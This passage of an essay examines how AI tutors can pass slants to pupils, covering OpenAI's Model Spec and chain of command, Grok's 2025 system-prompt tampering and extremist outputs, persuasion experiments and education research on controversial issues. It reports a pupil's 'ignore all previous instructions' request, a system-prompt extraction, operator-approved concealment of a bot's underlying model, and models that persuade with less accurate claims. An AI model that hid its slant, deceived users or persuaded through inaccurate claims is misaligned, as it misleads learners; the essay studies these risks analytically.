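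From the first layer to the last, changes mostly affect fewer pupils and become easier to see. The two prompts are an exception, because one person can quickly change them for a great many pupils, none of whom can see the change.

### OpenAI's chain of command

Instructions from different layers can conflict, as when a pupil demands the answer that her school has told the tutor to hold back. OpenAI settles such conflicts with a ranking that it calls the chain of command. In the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI (2025) published on 27 October 2025, the ranking has five levels:

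1. Root: fixed rules in the Spec, which nothing in a conversation can override.
2. System: rules that OpenAI sets in the Spec or in its own system messages, and can vary by product or by the user's age.
3. Developer: instructions from a customer who builds on OpenAI's models. OpenAI's "developer" is therefore the operator.
4. User: the learner's requests, along with defaults that she or the operator can explicitly override.
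5. Guideline: defaults that context alone can override.

For each reply, the model should collect the relevant instructions from the Spec and the conversation and rank each one by its source. It should then follow them, except any that conflicts with a higher-ranking instruction, has been replaced by a later one at the same level, or looks like a mistake. Web pages, search results and quoted text have no authority by default. The model can take facts from a pamphlet in an operator's library, but it shouldn't follow an instruction in the pamphlet to praise the ministry.

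OpenAI illustrates the ranking with a maths tutor that the operator has told to give a 9th-grade pupil hints but no solutions. When the pupil tells it to ignore all previous instructions and solve the problem, the tutor still gives a hint, because the operator outranks her. Few people would object to that. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a critique posted on the forum LessWrong, criticises the Spec for often drawing its examples from the "most convenient world".

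In its March 2026 account, OpenAI sorts the Spec's contents into hard rules and two kinds of default. Hard rules sit at the root and system levels. Most forbid things, such as helping to build weapons, and have little to do with reasoning. Fairness in marking is an exception, because the model should give the same proof the same score whether the pupil's name is Mike or Maria, and no operator can override this rule.

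The protections that OpenAI added for under-18s in December 2025 are also hard rules, covering dangers such as self-harm and sexual role-play. OpenAI's *Updating our Model Spec with teen protections* (2025) explains that the Spec's other principles still apply to both teenagers and adults, so a fourteen-year-old gets extra protection from dangerous content but largely the same rules on evidence as an adult.

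Truthfulness and objectivity are user-level defaults. Only an explicit instruction can change them, because OpenAI doesn't want them to shift with the mood of a conversation. The objectivity rule includes several reasoning norms. On factual questions, the model should use reliable sources and emphasise the positions with the strongest scientific support. On moral questions, it should generally give context without taking a stance, unless the question concerns something like slavery or genocide, which it should plainly call wrong. When there are several significant views, it should present the strongest arguments for each and give each space in proportion to both its acceptance and the evidence for it. Acceptance and evidence can conflict, since many popular beliefs have poor evidence behind them, and the rule doesn't set which takes priority.

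Guidelines are the easiest to change. Many concern tone and style, but OpenAI also made two important reasoning norms guidelines. The first is to express uncertainty. By default the model should use ordinary phrases such as "I think" and give percentages only when asked, so a pupil will seldom see the difference between 70% and 90% confidence. The second is that no topic is off limits merely because it is controversial. An operator can override this without naming any topic, by confining a tutor to a syllabus that leaves the controversies out.

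### What an operator may change

An operator can also reverse the model's default of objectivity. In one of OpenAI's examples, the operator tells the model to answer as an opponent of affirmative action. When a user asks whether it believes in affirmative action, the approved reply is "No", followed by an argument. OpenAI acknowledges that the user may not know about the instruction. Operators can override truthfulness too. In another example, the operator tells the model to play "Fred", a company's bot, and to hide that it runs on GPT-4. The approved reply follows that instruction.

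OpenAI relies on its usage policies to limit deception and may act against an operator's account after a violation. It also expects operators who impose overly restrictive rules to lose users to competitors. That is reasonable for a shopping assistant, since an annoyed customer can leave. But a pupil generally can't switch tutors mid-lesson, and a subtle slant may not annoy her. Still, a ban on one-sided instructions would rule out some useful tutors, such as one that plays the prosecutor in a mock trial or defends the Corn Laws to a history class.

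OpenAI has promised that in first-party, direct-to-consumer products such as ChatGPT, it will "never use system messages to intentionally compromise objectivity" or related principles. The promise covers only these products. OpenAI also says that customisation and localisation in them will not override anything above guideline level except where the law requires it, so state content rules could still apply.

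OpenAI encourages operators and the administrators of organisations' ChatGPT subscriptions to follow the same principles, but does not require them to. The promise therefore covers a student who opens ChatGPT at home, but not one whose tutor comes from another company, even if that tutor runs on the same model. It may not cover a student whose school administers her ChatGPT account.

The promise also covers only one layer. OpenAI could keep it and still retrain the model or rewrite its definition of objectivity. Because the promise concerns intentional changes, it would not have prevented an accident like the flattery of April 2025.

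### From "Don't try to change anyone's mind" to "Seek the truth together"

OpenAI has already rewritten one of its central reasoning norms. The first draft of the Model Spec, released in May 2024, included the default "Don't try to change anyone's mind". *Introducing the Model Spec* (2024) illustrates this default with a user who believes the Earth is flat. The model mentions that scientists agree it is roughly a sphere. When the user insists, the ideal reply is that everyone is entitled to their own beliefs and that the model isn't there to persuade. OpenAI rates a reply that calls the idea a misconception that goes against the evidence as non-ideal. It evidently had doubts about the rule, because it asked for feedback specifically on it, including on how to determine what is factual.

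The version published on 12 February 2025 (OpenAI, 2025) has a section headed "Seek the truth together" instead. The model still must not pursue its own agenda, but it should argue when a user asks it to. If someone writes that taxes are bad and invites the model to change their mind, it should make the case for taxes. The reply "I'm not here to convince you!", which is very close to the ideal answer in the 2024 version, is now listed as a violation. *Sharing the latest Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2025) describes a balance between not steering users and giving them critical feedback, which users had requested.

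The two cases aren't quite parallel, since the flat-Earther never asked for an argument. By October 2025 the recommended reply to him had also changed slightly. The new version states that the scientific consensus is against him, and then that the model isn't there to persuade him. A pupil who read the 2024 reply could conclude that people are entitled to differ about the shape of the Earth. The later reply doesn't concede this, though it still doesn't press the user to change his mind.

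OpenAI made this revision for users everywhere without needing any school or ministry to agree. About 1,000 people influenced some of the changes by taking part in pilot studies. The revision's effect on actual answers is harder to establish. When OpenAI released the 2024 draft, it had not yet used the document in that form, although parts of it came from guidance already in use.

Later revisions have attracted less notice, partly because OpenAI decided in February 2025 to stop writing a blog post about each one. In August 2026, OpenAI clarified how assistants should handle false or unsupported premises. That norm matters whenever a pupil asks why the water company hid the test and no one has yet shown that it did. The change takes up part of one sentence in OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, in an update mostly about teenagers' relationships with the chatbot.

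### The study-mode prompt

OpenAI's prompt for study mode became public on the day the feature launched. Simon Willison, a British programmer who writes about language models, asked ChatGPT for it. In *OpenAI: Introducing study mode*, Willison (2025) reports that he tried a few approaches and got the same text each time, which suggests that it was genuine. He posted the whole prompt on the code-sharing site GitHub (simonw, 2025).

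Nearly all of OpenAI's prompt is about guiding the pupil. The model should find out her level, and aim for a 10th-grade student if she doesn't say. It should build on what she already knows, ask one question at a time and check that she can restate the idea. In a quiz, it should give her two tries before revealing the answer. OpenAI forbids the model, in capital letters, to do her work for her. The prompt contains nothing about weighing evidence, choosing sources or handling questions people disagree about.

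A pupil who took the water story to study mode would therefore have got her norms of evidence mainly from the model's training, though the guiding style could still have affected her. OpenAI wanted the model to use hints and small steps "so the user discovers the answer for themselves". This suits algebra, but a disputed question may have no agreed answer to discover. A tutor that led her to an answer through a series of questions would be steering her, and she would probably find that harder to notice than a stated opinion.

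This prompt came from GPT-4o, which OpenAI retired from ChatGPT in February 2026. When OpenAI included study mode in ChatGPT for Teens that August, it described much the same approach. It also added a reminder that directs pupils to study mode when they seem to be taking a shortcut with their homework. The 2025 text shows how OpenAI first designed the mode, but it may differ from the current instructions, which the announcement doesn't reproduce.

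### Grok's instructions in 2025

Changes to xAI's instructions for Grok had far more obvious effects. In February 2025, users discovered that its system prompt included an instruction to ignore sources saying that Elon Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, an xAI co-founder, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone for confirmation, and that the company had removed it once users pointed it out.

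On 14 May, Grok began answering unrelated questions on the social network X with remarks about "white genocide" in South Africa. xAI said somebody had made an unauthorised change to Grok's prompt at about 3:15 that morning, directing it to give a specific response on a political topic. The company promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and set up a 24-hour monitoring team.

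Those measures did not prevent Grok from praising Hitler in July. A few days earlier, xAI had instructed Grok to assume that subjective viewpoints from the media are biased, and not to shy away from well-substantiated claims that are politically incorrect. It deleted the line about political incorrectness after the posts appeared. But in its apology on 12 July, xAI blamed a separate update to the code that feeds the bot. For 16 hours, the update had given Grok old instructions, including one to match the tone of the post it was answering, even when the post was extremist. xAI removed the old code and said that it would publish the new prompt.

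The February instruction and the July line about the media are rules about which sources to believe. Neither contains a view on any policy, but either could tilt a model's answers on hundreds of questions. People caught the changes largely because Grok replies in public on X, where thousands of users could compare its answers. A tutor that talks to one pupil at a time has no such audience, so a change like February's could last much longer.

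### "Is nuclear power safe?"

Suppose a fourteen-year-old asks a tutor built on an OpenAI model whether nuclear power is safe. Under the objectivity default, somebody first has to decide what kind of question this is. Part of it is factual, and the tutor should tell her plainly that nuclear power has killed far fewer people than coal per unit of electricity. But whether that makes it safe depends on how she weighs a rare disaster against steady harm from air pollution, and on what people today owe to those who will live near the waste. On those points, the tutor should explain the main views and let her decide.

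Even the factual part requires choosing a norm. Estimates of the eventual death toll from Chernobyl range from a few thousand to tens of thousands, largely because experts disagree about whether to count very small added risks across very large populations. A tutor that quotes only one figure makes that choice for the student.

People at every layer could alter what she learns:

| Layer | A change someone could make | Effect on her lesson |
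|---|---|---|
| Training data | The developer leaves out most regulators' reports | The tutor explains campaigners' arguments better than regulators' |
| Post-training | Graders reward answers that open with a verdict | She reads "yes" before she has thought to ask "compared with what?" |
| Behaviour specification | OpenAI starts to treat energy safety as a moral question | The tutor describes the views and withholds a conclusion, even about coal |
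| Developer's system prompt | An employee adds a line calling industry-funded research biased | The tutor discounts a whole class of studies, perhaps without telling her |
| Operator's prompt and library | A ministry that is building reactors supplies only its own booklets | The tutor advises her to compare sources, and all the sources agree |
| School's settings | The school turns off web search | She can't check whether recent news bears on the answer |
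| Teacher | The teacher has the class compare average deaths, then worst accidents | She finds that the choice of measure affects the answer |
| Learner | She asks for the best case against the first answer | She gets it, unless a higher-ranking instruction rules it out |

Anyone at the first five layers can influence what a student learns about nuclear power without writing that it is safe or dangerous. The ministry's booklets could be accurate on every page and still not explain why some countries closed their reactors.

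The ranking of instructions determines how much of this she can undo. If the ministry has told the tutor to use only its booklets, the tutor should follow that instruction over her request for the other side, because the operator outranks her. By default it should at least tell her that it can't do what she asked, as OpenAI's model does in an example where a user asks for the distance to the sun in miles and the operator has ruled out miles. If the ministry has supplied the booklets without any instruction about them, the tutor should make the case for the other side from what it learned in training. If she thinks to ask ChatGPT at home, it should do the same.

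## Does a teacher's or tutor's slant reach the learner?

A ministry can fill a tutor's library with its own booklets, but this matters only if pupils come away thinking differently. A slanted lesson on nuclear power could affect a fourteen-year-old in at least three ways. It could change her opinion, so that she wants more reactors. It could change her knowledge, if she learns one estimate of the Chernobyl death toll and never hears that there are others. Or it could change how she reasons, if she learns to dismiss any study that an industry paid for and does the same a year later with a study of sugar.

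Each effect needs its own test. Researchers can detect a change of opinion by asking the learner about reactors before and after the lesson, and a change in knowledge by giving her a quiz. To detect a change in reasoning, they have to give her evidence on a subject the lesson didn't cover and see how she uses it.

A change of opinion doesn't by itself show that a slant reached the learner. A pupil who warms to nuclear power after learning how many people coal kills may have changed her mind for a good reason. To tell whether a slant was responsible, researchers need to compare her with pupils who had a fuller lesson, or one slanted the other way.

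### China's politics textbooks

Between 2004 and 2010, nearly all of China's provinces introduced a new high-school politics course. The government was open about its purpose. In a 2001 document, the education ministry called for pupils to form "a correct worldview", and one of the textbook's authors predicted that it would influence a whole generation.

Cantoni, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Curriculum and Ideology*, took advantage of how the provinces introduced the course. Each province switched in a single year, and only for pupils starting high school. Pupils one year ahead kept the old textbooks until they graduated, so neighbouring year groups in the same province studied different courses.

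Year groups can differ for other reasons, such as age, so the researchers used a method called difference-in-differences. They compared the gap between neighbouring year groups in provinces where the course had changed with the gap between the same year groups in provinces where it hadn't. If trust in officials was five points higher in the younger group in a province that switched, and one point higher in a province that didn't, the estimated effect of the course would be four points. The estimate would be wrong if something else changed in the same provinces at the same time as the course and affected one year group but not the next. Cantoni and colleagues checked for differences in school spending, changes of provincial leader and existing trends, and their results held up.

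In a 2013 survey of nearly 2,000 Peking University undergraduates from 29 provinces, about 94% could pick out the cover of the textbook that their province and year group should have used.

Most of the survey measured opinions. Students who had taken the new course trusted officials more, thought bribery less common, considered China more democratic, and were warier of both unconstrained democracy and free markets. These changes were around 10–20% of a standard deviation, which would typically move a student from the middle of the group to between the 54th and 58th percentile. On the median question, the course persuaded about 8% of the students who would not otherwise have given the answer the government wanted.

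The survey found no reliable change in national identity, in political activities such as voting, or in whether students had worked with classmates from ethnic minorities. Environmental views shifted slightly away from what the government wanted, though this could be chance. But students who took the new course invested less in stocks and bonds.

The course also changed what students knew. The word "election" appears twice in the old textbook and 120 times in the new one, and students who used the new one were more likely to know that China holds elections for village heads and People's Congress representatives. Some may have rated China as more democratic because of these facts, and others because they accepted the textbook's view. Cantoni and colleagues couldn't separate the two explanations.

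The study didn't test reasoning directly, but its finding about trust is closely related. Students who took the new course trusted government officials more, while their trust in banks, foreign investors, NGOs and people in general stayed the same. Trust in officials is partly an opinion about them and partly a rule about whom to believe. A student who trusts officials more would presumably give more weight to an agency's statement about lead in the water, but this is an inference, since the researchers didn't give students an official statement to assess.

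The reform was also meant to bring more class discussion and less memorising, which might have affected reasoning more. Students reported no significant change in how their teachers taught, so the results show the effect of new content taught with the old methods.

Cantoni and colleagues argue that students didn't simply give approved answers, because the answers covered the whole scale and 65% of students rated their trust in local government at three or less out of five. The response rate is a bigger concern, since only 18.6% of invited students took part. In a follow-up survey on paper, 347 students who had skipped the online survey showed effects in the same direction on eight of twelve measures. Peking University students may also be unusual. They probably learned the textbook better than most students, which would make the effects larger, but they also have a reputation for criticizing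 the government, which would make the effects smaller.

### Evolution in American science standards

A curriculum can also pass on a well-supported conclusion that many families reject. Arold (2022), in *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom*, studied state standards for what American public schools should teach in science. Between 2000 and 2009, 22 states expanded their coverage of evolution and 15 reduced it. Arold used a score for each state's standards, from 0 for no coverage or a creationist treatment to 1 for very comprehensive coverage. He compared neighbouring year groups, much as Cantoni and colleagues had.

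| Data | Sample | Outcome | Effect of moving from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| National science test in grade 12 | Over 15,000 public-school pupils | Share of evolution questions answered correctly | Up 5.8 percentage points (average 32%) |
| General Social Survey | Over 1,800 adults | Agrees that humans developed from earlier animals | Up 33.3 percentage points (average 58%) |
| American Community Survey | Over 6 million adults | Works in life sciences | Up 0.035 percentage points, or 23% of the average |

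These figures come from Arold's working paper. The abstract of the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* version, also called *Evolution vs. Creationism in the Classroom* (2024), reports the same three findings. The figures give the effect of moving from one end of the scale to the other, and most reforms made a smaller change.

The test measured knowledge and the General Social Survey measured belief. The effect on belief is surprisingly large for a change in official documents, but imprecise. Its p-value of 0.003 implies a plausible range of very roughly 10 to 55 points. The direction is fairly certain, but the effect could be much smaller than the headline figure.

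Several other outcomes didn't change, which makes it less likely that the reforms coincided with a wider shift in attitudes. Pupils knew no more about other scientific topics. As adults, they were no less religious, and their political views and attitudes to other scientific questions were about the same. The reforms also showed no effect on knowledge of evolution in private schools, which don't have to follow the standards.

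If lessons on evolution had taught a general habit of following scientific evidence, pupils' answers to other scientific questions might have changed too. Those answers apparently didn't change, so pupils seem to have learned about evolution in particular. But Arold's surveys didn't ask anyone to weigh unfamiliar evidence, and they could have missed a moderate change in reasoning.

Teachers don't seem to have done this by pressing their own views on pupils. In a supplementary survey, biology teachers in states with fuller standards spent more time on evolution but were no more likely to give their own opinion of it. An AI tutor that never states a view could plausibly influence pupils in the same way, through what it covers and for how long. The effect on belief was large among people raised as mainline Protestants and smaller among those raised as Evangelicals or without a religion, whose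 families more often had firm views already.

### Nine minutes with a chatbot

Researchers have far more control in experiments with AI than in school reforms, because they can randomly assign people to different versions of a model. In the largest of these experiments, 76,977 British adults each talked with one of 19 language models (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*). Participants rated their agreement with a political statement from 0 to 100, discussed it with a model instructed to persuade them, and then rated their agreement again. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average.

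The study measured participants' opinions and the accuracy of what the models said, but not what participants learned. The more persuasive models typically moved opinion by around ten points compared with a control group. Conversation was 41% more persuasive than a written message for one model and 52% more for another. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained, or roughly four points.

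The models were persuasive mostly because of the information they gave. Telling a model to supply facts and evidence produced a shift of 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for telling it only to be as persuasive as possible. Techniques from psychology, such as appealing to the listener's moral values, did worse than that basic instruction. Each additional checkable claim was associated with a gain of about 0.3 points. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point.

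The most persuasive method in the study was to explain a subject with plenty of facts, as tutors do, so a tutor could manipulate a learner without flattery or psychological tricks. The claims don't have to be true to persuade, since the changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

The August 2024 and March 2025 versions of GPT-4o differed only in post-training, but the first moved opinion by 8.6 points and the second by 11.8. A school that kept the same tutor over those months could therefore have ended up with a more persuasive one without choosing it.

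Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, compared AI with professional and competitive persuaders. They recruited 56 elite debaters, including four world champions, let them choose the policy questions and paid them to prepare. The debaters moved opinion by 8.3 points, and AI moved it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48% of those who talked to AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24–34% of those who talked to humans, depending on the group. In the one case that measured behaviour, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations to Save the Children.

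Forty-three of the debaters came back for coaching, in which they practised against the AI and saw what it would have written in their place. They still trailed it by 4.1 points. But the gap disappeared when the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 50 words, sent at the speed of a human typist. The AI's advantage had come largely from writing replies of nearly 300 words almost instantly.

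A tutor that asks one short question at a time, as OpenAI told ChatGPT's study mode to do, might therefore influence opinions less than an assistant that writes an essay. None of these experiments tested a tutor that leads a pupil to a conclusion through questions, so this style could have its own effects.

### Models that lean without announcing it

The models in both Hackenburg experiments openly argued for a position. A slanted tutor would more likely answer questions as if it were neutral. *Biased LLMs can Influence Political Decision-Making* (Fisher, Feng and colleagues, 2024) came closer to this in an experiment with 299 American Democrats and Republicans. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 hidden instructions to lean liberal, lean conservative or stay neutral, and told participants only that they would be using AI language models.

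Each participant did two tasks, in random order. In one, they used the model to learn about obscure topics, such as covenant marriage, a type of marriage that is harder to end. About 81% of the opening messages asked what the topic was, much as a pupil might. Participants' views shifted toward the model's slant even when it went against their own party. Democrats who talked to the conservative model became more conservative on the topics than Democrats who talked to the neutral one, and Republicans who talked to the liberal model became less supportive of the conservative topic.

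In the other task, participants played a mayor dividing a budget among four services. Democrats who talked to the conservative model cut education's share by an average of 5.7 percentage points and raised veterans' services by 5.5. Republicans who talked to the liberal model cut public safety by 6.6 points and raised education by 5.0. These are changes in opinions and decisions. Noticing the bias did not seem to protect people, but that comparison is weaker because Fisher and colleagues didn't assign anyone to notice it.

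On the topics that liberals usually support, the neutral model also moved both parties in a liberal direction, and the liberal model had no additional effect. The neutral model may have had a slant of its own, or people who knew nothing about the Lacey Act, a wildlife-protection law from 1900, may have liked it once they learned what it does. Fisher and colleagues suggest that partisans don't have settled positions on such obscure issues. The experiment had no group that read a balanced account written by people, so it can't show how much of the change was due to slant and how much to ordinary learning.

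Pupils also use AI to write, and a model can influence their opinions this way without making an argument. *Writing with AI help can shift your opinions* (Waldron, 2023) describes an early experiment in which Maurice Jakesch asked more than 1,500 people to write a paragraph on whether social media is good for society. Some had an AI assistant that suggested text favoring one side. They were twice as likely as people without AI to write a paragraph agreeing with the assistant, and were also more likely to say afterwards that they held that opinion.

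Williams-Ceci and colleagues followed this up with two preregistered experiments on 2,582 people, reported in *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*. Participants' stated attitudes again moved towards the assistant's position. The topics included standardised testing, the death penalty and voting rights for felons, according to Science News' *AI auto-complete may subtly shape views on social issues* (2026). Mor Naaman of Cornell University told the magazine that few people realise AI is pushing them in this way.

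A pupil who accepts half a sentence from an assistant may feel that the thought was hers, because she then defends it herself. The Jakesch and Williams-Ceci experiments measured participants' stated opinions, so they don't show whether participants' standards of evidence also changed.

### Arguing people out of false beliefs

The same persuasive ability could do some good. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand reported that AI chatbots could talk people out of conspiracy beliefs. Their work raised the hope that a patient chatbot with a good command of the evidence might persuade people whom leaflets or frustrated relatives can't.

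But AI can also persuade people to adopt conspiracy beliefs, as Hackenburg and colleagues note in their 2026 review of earlier work, so the benefit depends on who instructs the model and what they want. Losing one false belief also doesn't make someone better at spotting the next. A person could stop believing the Moon landings were fake because an AI gave her good answers about the photographs, then fall for a rumour about vaccines for the same reasons she had believed the first claim. She might also learn to settle such questions by asking the AI, which would work only as long as the AI was reliable.

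In *Understanding and Supporting Online Discussion with Opinionated Chatbots*, Song, Yang and colleagues (2026) had 83 people prepare for an online discussion by using a chatbot that opposed them, agreed with them or gave both sides. Those who faced opposition trusted the chatbot less but changed their opinions more. Song and colleagues take this as a sign that they became more open to revising their views. They may be right, but the opposing chatbot could also just have been persuasive. To find out, researchers would have to test whether these people also became more willing to revise views that the chatbot had never challenged.

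### From persuading adults to tutoring children

The chatbots in these experiments argued briefly with adults in online surveys, which is a poor model of tutoring. Tutoring can last for years, and a pupil may meet the same framing dozens of times. Her school has told her to use the tutor, her marks may depend on learning what it explains, and she may have few settled views. These differences suggest that a tutor could have more influence than the chatbots did, and the Chinese and American school reforms show that lessons can have effects that last for years.

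Other differences point the other way. Most tutors have no instructions to persuade anyone, and many lessons are on apolitical topics such as fractions. Zu (2026), in *Talking Politics with Artificial Intelligence*, found political content in only 3.9% of 4.3 million conversations with AI, and most of those users wanted practical help such as information or a draft. His data came from public services and shared conversations, so the percentage could be different in schools. It also understates how often AI can pass on reasoning norms, because nonpolitical questions, such as those about a diet or a battle, can also involve choosing whom to believe.

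Pupils also hear from teachers, parents and friends, who may correct a slant, but this protection is incomplete. Chinese students knew that the government had political reasons for its textbooks and could read other views online, yet the new course still changed their opinions.

A tutor with a consistent slant would probably change pupils' opinions and knowledge on the subjects it covers, but how much is far harder to say. Multiplying the effect of a nine-minute chat by the number of lessons in a school year would not give a reliable estimate, because pupils might get used to the slant, forget it between lessons or start to notice it.

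There is much less evidence on reasoning. None of the studies described here measured whether a reasoning norm passed from an AI to a learner. Marchal and colleagues suggest that an epistemic agent could change how people evaluate evidence, but their paper is conceptual and includes no experiment.

The closest result comes from *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, in which participants judged whether groups of twelve faces were on the whole more sad or more happy. After each answer, they saw a biased AI's judgement and could change their own, which they did about a third of the time when the AI disagreed. Working with the AI also made people's own judgements more biased, so the experiment shows that people can absorb a tendency from an AI as well as individual answers. But a tendency to see faces as sad is very different from a rule about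 how far to trust a health agency.

### A trial that would measure reasoning

Researchers could test for such a rule directly by randomly assigning classes of fourteen-year-olds to one of three tutors for a term. All three tutors would run on the same model, cover the same topics and withhold a verdict on disputed questions.

- The agency-first tutor would teach pupils to start from official sources and depart from them only for a specific reason.
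- The interests-first tutor would teach pupils to ask who gains from a claim and to look for someone independent who has checked it.
- The comparison tutor would give the same facts with no advice about sources.

Both sets of advice are defensible, so no pupil would get lessons the researchers thought were bad. Parents would still have to consent, and every class would finish with a lesson on both approaches. Everyone in a class would have the same tutor, because classmates talk to each other. The researchers would also read a sample of conversations to check that each tutor taught its assigned norm, since models don't always follow the method they recommend.

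Pupils would take the main test on paper, without AI, a week after the term ended and again six months later. It would use real past cases that no tutor had mentioned, such as a dispute over whether a toy was dangerous. They would read a claim and say how likely it was to be true, then read an official denial and answer again.

Researchers can work out how much weight she gave the denial by applying Bayes' theorem backwards to her two answers. A fall from 50% to 20% means she treated the denial as four times as likely if the claim is false as if it is true. A fall to 33% means she treated it as twice as likely. Researchers would average the logarithms of these factors, so that a pupil who moves by a factor of four in one direction offsets a pupil who moves by the same factor in the other. If agency-first pupils gave official denials more weight than interests-first pupils did, on cases neither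 group had studied, a reasoning norm would have passed from the tutor to the pupils.

Some pupils, chosen at random, would see the same denial attributed to an independent laboratory, to separate trust in agencies from a general readiness to change one's mind. The agency would turn out to be right in some cases and wrong in others, which would show whether either group had become better at telling them apart. Separate questions on the term's topics would measure opinions and knowledge. If the groups differed only on those questions, it would mean that pupils had picked up conclusions or facts without the rule.

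The trial would have to be big. Suppose the true difference between two groups is 0.15 standard deviations, in the middle of the range that Cantoni and colleagues found. Researchers would need about 700 pupils in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it, if they could assign pupils individually. Assigning whole classes would take more pupils, because classmates tend to resemble each other and so each adds less information. If class membership accounts for 5% of the variation in scores, the number rises to about 1,530 per group, or 62 classes of 25. Three groups would need 186 classes and about 4,650 pupils. With another 62 classes, researchers could add a group with no AI tutor and find out whether a tutor that gives no advice about sources still changes how pupils judge them.

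## Which questions should be taught as open?

Germany and England both expect teachers to cover disputed questions without pressing one answer on the class. Teachers therefore have to know which questions are open, meaning that they should present them without endorsing one answer. A teacher who treats too few questions as open presents her opinions as facts. Treating too many as open creates false balance, and pupils may conclude that even settled facts, such as the shape of the Earth, are matters of opinion.

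### Three criteria

Philosophers of education have mostly argued about three ways to draw the line:

- By the epistemic criterion, a question is open if people can hold contrary views on it without being unreasonable.
- By the political criterion, it is open if the public values of a liberal democracy, such as equal rights and free speech, don't settle it.
- By the behavioural criterion, it is open if people in fact disagree about it.

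Robert Dearden, a British philosopher, set out the epistemic criterion in 1981, and Michael Hand gave it its best-known defence in 2008. In *When to teach for belief*, Tillson (2017) finds two arguments in Hand's work. The first is that teachers should teach as true whatever the evidence clearly supports, because if they stay neutral just because some people disagree, pupils will learn that agreement matters more than evidence. The second is that teachers shouldn't push an answer when the evidence is indecisive, because they could convince the class only by using something besides the evidence. Hand considers that indoctrination unless the pupils regard the teacher as an expert on the subject.

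Neither argument quite works. Tillson accepts a reply to the first from Warnick and Spencer Smith (2014), in *The Controversy Over Controversies*. When a maths teacher sets a problem and keeps the answer to herself, pupils assume that she wants them to find it, not that there is no answer. Tillson replies to the second argument that someone can have good reasons for a belief even if those reasons aren't strong enough to oblige everyone else to share it. A teacher could pass on such a belief honestly by giving the reasons.

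Tillson bases his own, narrower defence on what is at stake. He imagines a world in which only doctors know that smoking causes cancer. A smoker with lung cancer asks his doctor why nobody told him, and the doctor replies, "you never asked". Tillson argues that keeping quiet is morally wrong when the evidence is decisive and ignorance does serious harm. He would also look for expert consensus before a teacher taught something as true, since most teachers know their subjects second-hand. In *Revisited* (2025), Hand surveys the objections to the original version and continues to defend it.

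The hardest problem with the epistemic criterion is that someone has to decide which views are reasonable, and people tend to find their own side's views more reasonable. In *Controversies about Controversial Issues in Democratic Education*, the American education researcher Diana Hess describes a teacher who belonged to Amnesty International and taught that the death penalty was wrong. The teacher didn't think she was taking sides, because she thought the question had a clear right answer.

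The political criterion depends less on the teacher's own convictions. It explains why a state school can teach that racism is wrong but shouldn't teach that God exists. The school acts for all citizens, who are supposed to share a commitment to equality but don't share a religion. Equality and free speech have no bearing on the age of the Earth, though, so the political criterion needs a separate rule for facts. Tillson describes philosophers who combine the two, relying on science where it can answer a question and on the community's agreement for moral and political questions. But a community can agree on something terrible, as many did when they accepted slavery.

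Some liberal philosophers would limit even the epistemic criterion to what politically reasonable citizens can accept. Tillson (2023) argues in *On Deciding The Aims and Content of Public Schooling* that this restriction leads to absurd results, which its defenders can avoid only by undermining their own position.

The behavioural criterion is the easiest to apply. A teacher can look at a poll without judging who is reasonable, so her politics are less likely to affect her decision. But somebody disagrees about almost everything, including whether the Holocaust happened. Requiring a minimum number of dissenters wouldn't help much, because any number would be arbitrary and a determined group could recruit enough people to reach it.

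### How questions open and close

In *The Political Classroom*, Hess and Paula McAvoy try to improve the behavioural criterion. According to Jordan (2021), in *Engaging controversy in the classroom*, they ask whether an issue has traction in public life, for example on ballots, in courts, in party platforms or in political movements, and reject the idea that any disagreement is enough. One person who thinks women shouldn't vote doesn't reopen the question, but a major party that campaigned to end women's suffrage might. Hess and McAvoy favour this test because they want to prepare pupils to take part in the political debates of their own time.

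The same question can be open for one generation and settled for the next. Hess's example is women's suffrage, which once divided Americans and now has almost universal support. She describes issues that are moving between open and settled as "tipping". When *The Political Classroom* came out in 2015, same-sex marriage was tipping from open to settled in the United States. Issues can also tip from settled to open. In an interview published in winter 2017–18, Hess told the American education magazine Kappan that there was a great deal of debate about questions "that we thought were settled".

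The arguments for letting women vote were about as good in 1900 as they are now, so a teacher in 1900 could have used the epistemic criterion to teach that women should vote, even though most governments still refused. The behavioural criterion would have required her to present both sides. The epistemic criterion lets a teacher who follows the evidence contradict a mistaken majority, but a teacher who is merely sure of herself could also use it to teach her own view as settled.

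Hess limits the traction test by separating empirical questions, which observation or experiment can answer, from policy questions about what to do. She told Kappan that whether humans are changing the climate is a settled empirical question, while what to do about it is an open policy question. For empirical questions, she and McAvoy advise teachers to rely on experts. In effect, they use the epistemic criterion for facts and a strict behavioural one for policy. But Jordan, who teaches history, recognizes that if a party that can win elections rejects the experts, the facts become politically contested, and a teacher who sides with the experts will look partisan to many parents.

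### Five test cases

The atrocity in the table is the mass killing of Armenians in the Ottoman Empire from 1915. Most historians who study it call it genocide. Turkey's government accepts that many Armenians died but rejects that description.

| Question | Epistemic criterion | Political criterion | Behavioural criterion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did humans evolve from earlier animals? | Settled | Open, unless science decides factual questions | Open in the United States |
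| Are humans the main cause of recent warming? | Settled | Open, unless science decides factual questions | Open where a large party or movement denies it |
| Is abortion morally wrong? | Open | Open | Open |
| Does raising the minimum wage cost jobs? | Open for moderate rises | Open | Open |
| Was the killing of the Armenians genocide? | Settled | Open, unless historians decide factual questions | Open in Turkey |

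Abortion is an open question by all three criteria. Thoughtful people disagree about when a foetus acquires the moral standing of a person, and public values support both the protection of life and a woman's control of her own body. Even so, many teachers leave it out. When Hess talked with a group of high-school teachers about which Supreme Court cases to cover, nearly all said they didn't teach *Roe v. Wade*, the 1973 ruling on abortion rights. Some feared an uproar, but more often they felt too strongly about abortion to trust themselves to be fair.

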